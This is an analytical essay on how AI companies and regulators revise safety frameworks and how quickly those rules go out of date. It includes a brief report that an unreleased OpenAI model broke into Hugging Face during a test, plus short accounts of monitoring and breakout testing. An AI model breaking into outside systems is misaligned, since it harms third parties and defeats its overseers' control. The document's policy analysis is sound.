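Although Anthropic had given up the pledge, in late November 2026 it delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards a model must meet before training begins. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

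Earlier that month, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he had promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This promise closely resembles the old pledge, but he made it in a speech, and shareholders may now press the company to move faster.

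### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research three times since version 2.2. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if the company could use AI to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also counts if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The pace must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over three or more model generations without much help from AI.

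Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean. Suppose that in a normal year companies train models with three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled if companies achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not double the pace, because experiments also need computing power, and Anthropic points out that twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

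The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI tools would double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, so overall progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could well continue instead of accelerating. That follows if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. But if the shortage ended, the pace could quickly double, and the company might have little time to add the safeguards.

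Anthropic had trouble applying this kind of threshold before it made these changes. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It issued version 3.0 of its framework two weeks later.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later checked Anthropic's judgement from inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, was low. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

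Anthropic and METR disagreed partly over how to report a number close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers could not check the figure themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers.

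Whether a model has crossed the threshold also affects outside scrutiny. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk report both covers models that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold and is heavily redacted in its public version. METR gained access before Anthropic had publicly declared the threshold crossed, so the condition did little harm in this case. In November, Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its share sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

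### OpenAI's framework and the rewrite of 2026

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and labelled it a beta. The second version (OpenAI, 2025) followed 484 days later, on 15 April 2025.

| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | Nothing above "medium" risk | "High" allowed with adequate safeguards | Partly a change of terms |
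| A rival has released a critical-risk model | No exception to the limit | OpenAI may consider releasing a similar one | Loosened |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Tracked as a dangerous capability | Left to terms of service and monitoring | Dropped |
| Misaligned AI inside the company | Barely mentioned | A prominent subject | Tightened |

Fortune (2025) reported the change in the first row as a higher limit on risk. But by the usual account, the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 categories describe what the model can do before them, so a "high" model with good safeguards might have counted as "medium" under the old system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version made "stronger requirements" for reducing risk sufficiently.

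The exception for rivals is a clearer loosening. OpenAI reportedly attached conditions, including that it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It adopted the exception ten months before Anthropic made its own pledge depend on competitors, so OpenAI had already loosened its commitments when GovAI raised the concern that companies would copy each other's weaker promises.

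Critics disagreed about the new version's merits. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post also expresses doubts about the thresholds, especially for computer security. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the removal of the persuasion category. The 2023 version had rated a model Critical if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI said it dropped the category because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

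In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it would rewrite the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. The announcement came 490 days after the second version, almost the same as the interval between the first and second versions. OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, among other models, under the first version, and o3 and GPT-5 under the second.

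OpenAI has added safeguards without waiting for the rewrite. It now requires a system that checks every token (a word or part of a word) a model processes during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The rule covers all models at least as capable as one called Sol. The checks add about 20 per cent to the computing cost. An American agency would normally need a new rulemaking to impose such a costly requirement.

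OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes further changes. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. The company says it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time.

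These changes made OpenAI's practice stricter, but the company had apparently not published a third version of its framework by late November. Until it does, it can relax the new measures without amending the document that outsiders use to judge it.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond current law. The new document includes a procedure for updating and approving it. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, which Calvin criticised for containing no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. A company with two documents can meet its legal duties through one while changing the other as it likes.

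Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, has a comparable policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. By the usual account, the company published it in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, at intervals of about eight months. The September revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, which is much the same risk.

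### Comparisons with established risk management

Under established risk-management standards, an organisation usually decides how much risk it will accept before it assesses a hazard. The European standard for machine controls, for example, gives a range of dangerous failures per hour for each performance level. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that risk is contained but states no probability. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

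SaferAI, a French non-profit, reportedly graded the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025 against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The exact scores depend on how the graders chose and weighted the criteria, and a company may take precautions that its written framework leaves out. But even the best framework scored poorly, so a few careless companies are unlikely to explain the low scores.

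A defender of the frameworks can reply that engineers have tested thousands of contactors and so know how often they fail, while nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. An invented probability would give false precision. This explains why the frameworks lack numbers for rare disasters, but it is a weaker excuse for more ordinary gaps, such as not stating how often safeguards may fail in tests.

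The frameworks also differ in who checks the work. EU law requires a government-approved body to assess some machines that learn. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and its policy bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company. Anthropic must show them nearly complete risk reports and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers may criticise the company but not disclose confidential information. The policy also calls for a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not on whether its decisions were safe.

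### Whether the author of a standard weakens it more easily

Companies revise their own standards faster than public bodies do. Anthropic amended its policy four times within 134 days of version 3.0, whereas the fastest change among the industrial cases, the higher speed limit for automated lane keeping, took two years. Changes to Anthropic's policy require a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, approval by the board and consultation with the Trust.

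AI companies can add safeguards quickly as well as remove them. OpenAI began monitoring Astra's use of tools within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, while NFPA took more than five years after the Arizona explosion to require a test that burned a whole battery enclosure. Anthropic gave the Trust new powers over external review two months after version 3.0.

Several of the loosened requirements, however, changed around the time they would have started to constrain the company that set them. Anthropic extended its testing interval after missing a deadline. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, based on the release date usually given for Claude Opus 4. It dropped the pledge two weeks after saying that it was getting harder to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's main loosening fits this pattern less well, because no rival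 had released a comparable critical-risk model when OpenAI added the exception.

The timing doesn't prove bad faith. People often discover what is wrong with a requirement when they first try to follow it, and Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of its changes. It said, for instance, that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the overall risk. Employers also criticized the power-press rule as its deadline approached, and some of their objections were sound.

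Standards set through public procedures can also be weakened. OSHA removed the power-press rule, and European officials extended the life of EN 954-1. But unions could question OSHA's reasons at a hearing and then in court, where judges found the reasoning incomplete. Anthropic's employees, customers and critics can read its reasons for revising its policy in a public list of changes, but they cannot make the company defend them before it acts. The policy allows Anthropic to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker requirement until it applies.

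## Public standards for advanced AI and proposals for keeping them current

The European Union lets AI companies write their own safety frameworks, but in 2025 it published a code of practice on what a framework should contain and how often a company should reassess it. The code covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different kinds of task. It is a provisional standard because the AI Act lets companies rely on it only until a harmonised standard is available.

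### A voluntary code with a legal purpose

The code's safety chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, meaning those that are at least as capable as the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market. According to the European Commission, the law presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Companies choose whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly did, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it meets its legal duties, but no presumption of conformity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under the original text of *Article 56 Codes of practice*, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Union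 removed that power in July 2026, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The legal deadline was 2 May, so the code was ten weeks late and came out 23 days before companies' duties began. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final text.

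### Changes between the drafts and the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the drafters had refined the commitments in response to comments but kept the objectives. By the usual account, that draft had 16 safety and security commitments, while the final text has 10. The drafters merged several commitments, so the lower number does not prove that anyone weakened the code. For example, protection for employees who report problems had its own commitment in the March draft and became part of a measure on "healthy risk culture" in the final text in July.

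The list of risks that every company must assess also became shorter, and this is better evidence of weakening. By the usual account, the first draft listed six:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- manipulation
- large-scale discrimination
- automated AI research

The final text requires every company to assess only the first four, but Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to search for other risks, using information about incidents and similar models. A company that finds a serious risk of discrimination must therefore deal with it, but the company decides whether it has found one.

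The code partly formalized existing practice, since several companies had published frameworks before it appeared. It also added duties that no company had set for itself, such as showing a regulator the complete framework.

### How the code deals with change

Samwald and colleagues tried to make the code last by requiring each framework to be at least *state of the art*, in line with the best methods available at the time. A framework that satisfied the code in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027 even if nobody amends the text. The code also lets a company use a different method if it can show equal or better results. As with safety cases for automated vehicles, the drawback is that regulators can become stricter or more lenient without any visible change in the rules.

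A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework no longer works. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company. The company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also estimate when it will first have a model in a higher risk category than any of its current models, which should give it some warning before it needs stronger safeguards. Whenever it changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

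The code has a slower timetable. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, issued with the final text, had called for reviews at about that interval so that companies could plan. After a revision, the European Commission will invite companies to sign the new version, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. A stricter code would therefore apply only to companies that accepted it. Other companies would still have to comply with the AI Act, but could choose how to show that they did.

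The Commission had apparently not revised the code by early December 2026, but it had begun to explain it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. Such guidance can change what companies do much sooner than an amendment could.

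The AI Office has been able to seek fines since 2 August 2026, after a year of treating signatories leniently. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result.

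Uuk also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity would help with revision as well as enforcement, because a regulator that cannot see how well safeguards perform will struggle to tell which requirements have stopped working.

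### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the technical detail but missed their deadline, usually given as April 2025. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the EU's stated reasons for its July 2026 law, cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons compliance was harder than expected.

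In that law, the EU postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had reportedly first proposed to start the requirements when the standards were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead and advises companies not to expect another extension.

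A fixed date prevents a standards committee from delaying the law by working slowly, which matters because companies that must comply often have seats on the committee. But the EU has already moved these dates once. If the standards are late again, officials will have to choose between keeping the dates and postponing them, as they did in 2009 with EN 954-1, when they gave machine builders two more years.

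Systems already on the market before these dates are also exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch products just before the deadline. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

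The July 2026 law substantively revised the AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force, tightening some rules and loosening others.

| Subject | Change in July 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Requirements postponed | Loosened |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to support it, but need not ensure a sufficient level | Loosened |
| Codes of practice | Commission loses the power to give them general validity | Loosened |
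| Banned uses | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026 | Tightened |

The speed is consistent with the industrial cases. Companies stood to gain from the postponement, and the new bans addressed a visible harm that few people defended.

### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

California requires companies to have a safety framework but largely lets them decide how strict it is. Its 2025 law on frontier AI is usually described as applying mainly to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

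Such a company can legally weaken its framework, as long as it explains the change afterwards. The legal requirement changes whenever the company changes its framework, so government delay can hardly make it outdated, but it offers little protection against deliberate weakening. The law does require companies to describe how they take account of national and international standards. It does not name particular editions, so it cannot end up citing an outdated one.

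From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether lawmakers should update the law's definitions, including which models it covers. Like the 2021 mandate on car seats, this requires a step toward a new rule but not the rule itself. A yearly report makes it harder for lawmakers to overlook an outdated threshold, but they can still ignore the recommendation.

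New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By most accounts, the state amended it to follow California's law more closely and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers and report every year. An office with continuing responsibility may notice problems sooner than a legislature would, but NHTSA had the responsibility and the staff and still did not revise its seat standard.

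The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Companies can change how they carry it out without waiting for a rulemaking, but they can also stop following it without breaking the law.

### How much AI can change between reviews

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months among the most recent models. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows over t months by a factor of

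2^(t/d)

Over a three-year cycle, the length grows by a factor of 512 if it doubles every four months (nine doublings), and by a factor of about 35 if it doubles every seven months (just over five doublings).

| Interval | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Longest gap between reviews of a company's framework, in the EU code and California | 8 times | 3.3 times |
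| 16 months | Postponement for most high-risk systems in the EU | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| 24 months | Longest gap between reviews of the EU code | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | NFPA's usual cycle for the electrical code | 512 times | 35 times |
| 60 months | Longest first period for an ISO standard | 32,768 times | 380 times |

Suppose a standards body publishes a standard when leading models can do tasks that take a person one hour. Three years later, at the slower rate, leading models could do tasks that take 35 hours, or most of a working week. At the faster rate, the figure would be 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. The five-year figures are too speculative to plan around, since a trend this steep may well slow or speed up before then.

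Task length is also an imperfect measure of risk. A model that succeeds half the time is often too unreliable for ordinary use, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can try again. Some dangerous tasks are short, such as answering a technical question about a pathogen. Most of METR's tasks are tidy problems with clear success criteria, while real projects involve other people and unclear goals. Risk also depends on a model's safeguards and on who has access to it, which METR's measure doesn't cover.

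The measure becomes less reliable as models improve. To test a model on month-long tasks, researchers have to invent them and pay experts to spend a month on each. They can afford only a few, so one or two lucky successes can change the estimate considerably. Once a model completes nearly all the available tasks, its score shows only that its limit lies beyond them.

Parts of a standard can become outdated at different rates, and a standard does not weaken in proportion to the length of the tasks models can do. A duty to report serious incidents may still make sense after that length has doubled nine times, a 512-fold increase, while a list of particular tests may be useless after two doublings. A body that put the tests in a separate document could revise them every few months without changing the reporting duty.

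### Splitting the work between slow and fast bodies

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, propose a similar split, but between institutions. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards at bodies such as ISO, rival organisations, governments and companies. Their case study was standards for fairness in *large language models*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and they caution that it may not represent other subjects.

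The interviewees respected ISO's procedures but found them slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, so at METR's faster rate there would be 4.5 to nine doublings before the first edition appears. Efforts to involve more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some big technology companies placed experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote, while OpenAI and several other makers of advanced AI were largely absent.

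Many existing standards on bias also assume an older kind of AI that sorts people into groups. For a system that accepts or rejects job applicants, an engineer can compare acceptance rates between men and women. It's much harder to say what a fair result is for a model that writes text on any subject. Countries also disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for comparing selection rates would be illegal to apply in Britain.

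Roberts and Ziosi rejected replacing ISO altogether with newer organisations, as largely happened for internet standards. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, while AI companies have less reason to agree on standards that mainly protect other people. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that ISO should rely on its faster procedures, because these would still be slow compared with AI development and could let companies push texts through with less scrutiny.

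They recommend that ISO and similar bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. More agile partners would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. These partners could include industry consortia and *AI safety institutes*, the government bodies that test advanced models. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to test for dangerous capabilities, while an institute published and updated the tests. Roberts and Ziosi found that ISO's links with the institutes were weak. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also gives the institutes a central role, with several parallel ways to contribute to standards.

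Battery safety has a similar arrangement, in which NFPA writes the general standard and UL writes the fire test. UL revised its test often, but the revisions did not help while it kept the wrong assumption about how fires start. An AI testing body could make the same mistake if it kept adding harder questions to its tests when the danger came from models that behave differently once deployed. It would need access to incident reports so that it could compare its tests with actual incidents.

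The two bodies also have to coordinate, which NFPA and UL did not fully do on the large-scale fire test. If an AI standard required "state-of-the-art" testing before any institute had published a method, companies would probably choose their own methods.

The faster partner may also lack independence. Industry consortia have the necessary expertise, but their members may write the tests for their own products. A safety institute has less of a conflict of interest, but it depends on government funding and on companies giving it access to their models. Congress gave regulators 90 days to reject changes to private standards for infant products, and governments could reserve a similar right over AI tests written by consortia.

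### A standing board for AI audits

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing standards for AI audits without also creating an institution to maintain them is "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent standards that nobody follows. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees made the related complaint that companies felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents.

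Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would write auditing standards and keep updating them. This would address one cause of lock-in, which is that often nobody is responsible for revising a standard. The board could also compare results across companies, which a committee that dissolves after publishing its standard cannot do.

But permanent bodies can be slow to revise their standards, as OSHA's chemical limits and the NRC's cladding limits show. A board for AI audits would probably also need a timetable for revisions and a rule for what happens if it misses a date.

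The board's membership would matter just as much. If companies held enough seats to block a change, they could use the board to stop revisions indefinitely. Manufacturers on NFPA's battery committee could in theory block urgent amendments, but their interests differ. The makers of advanced AI are fewer and sell similar products, so they might find it easier to agree.

### Private standards where there is no law

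Another suggestion is to use private standards as a second-best form of regulation when lawmakers cannot agree on a law or keep one current. A private committee can set a standard without a legislature, and customers, insurers or courts may then press companies to follow it.

Euro NCAP's ratings are the best industrial example of this working. Roberts and Ziosi report that companies have rarely adopted the voluntary international standards for AI. In some industries, a few large buyers can require their suppliers to hold a certificate, but AI models have buyers in every sector, so few customers have that much power over a supplier. Models also change so often that a certificate may soon be out of date.

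A private standard can still become the basis for a public one, as SAE's seat test and the ACGIH chemical list did. Both then stayed in law for decades, so AI committees should perhaps write even voluntary standards on the assumption that a regulator short of time might copy them, as OSHA copied the power-press code.

### Expiry clauses and automatic triggers

With a two-year expiry clause, the EU code would lapse in July 2027 unless the Commission renewed it. Officials might renew an old text at the last minute to avoid having none, but they are less likely to do so if the law provides a stricter fallback. Congress used such a fallback for contaminated blood in 1991. The EU could similarly provide that, if the AI Office misses a review date, its most recent draft applies to every company that has signed the code.

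Expiry dates can also do harm if they end the power to update a rule. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change some details, including the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. This power lasts five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Either body can also block an individual change by objecting within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

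The compute threshold may well need such changes. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a company could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 3.7 × 10²³, one twenty-seventh as many, and the automatic presumption would not apply to the new model. Meanwhile, companies with more money to spend would pass the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation, but it has no deadline for doing so.

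A *review trigger* is an event that starts a review. Under the EU code, a serious incident or a major change in a model's abilities already requires an early assessment of the company's framework. The AI Office may also update the code itself in response to new technology or new risks, but no particular event obliges it to. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one year into the two-year review period. The Commission asked questions about such incidents, but the code set no deadline for deciding whether the text needed to change.

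Progress in AI could also trigger reviews. Suppose the AI Office had to begin a review whenever the length of tasks that models can complete quadrupled. Reviews would come every eight months if the length doubled every four months, and every 14 months if it doubled every seven. Reviews would stop if progress stopped, unless the two-year limit also applied.

It is difficult to choose a trigger for review that an outsider can verify. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has proved hard to apply, and task length has its own measurement problems. An incident is easier to recognise, but waiting for one means that someone may already have been hurt. Too many triggers would also force a committee into constant emergency reviews. It might be better to use several indicators and give an independent panel a short deadline to decide whether they justify a review.

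Even a well-designed trigger only starts a review, and required reviews prompted very few of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied. An effective trigger would need to lead to a decision that the regulator must explain in public, and preferably to a default that applies if the regulator does nothing.

### Whether to wait for better methods

Some of the evidence supports waiting to set standards. Researchers still disagree about how to test advanced models, and a standard that names a test encourages companies to spend money on passing that test. NHTSA's first test for car seats is still law after nearly 60 years. A company that meets a poor standard can also cite it in court as proof that it took care, as carmakers did. Large companies can absorb the cost of early rules more easily than small ones, and may later defend those rules because the rules keep competitors out.

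Supporters of early standards reply that waiting leaves no minimum in place. The first minimum for car seats was hardly better than nothing, but the early standards for steering columns, door locks and roofs probably saved many lives. Waiting also doesn't necessarily lead to better methods. OSHA took more than 38 years to finish its silica standard, and workers kept breathing the dust during that time.

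The objection that standards can freeze bad methods in place is strongest against a standard that prescribes one particular test. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents, keep records or let outsiders examine a model, because these will produce useful information whichever test turns out to be best. NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles imposes a duty of this kind, and the agency amended it after four years.

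A weak first standard does the most damage if it also prevents anyone else from adopting a stronger one. The federal seat standard had this effect because Congress had barred the states from setting their own. Congress would repeat that arrangement if it passed a light federal standard for AI while blocking state laws like California's. To limit the damage, Congress could let the block expire unless a federal agency had revised the standard by a fixed date.
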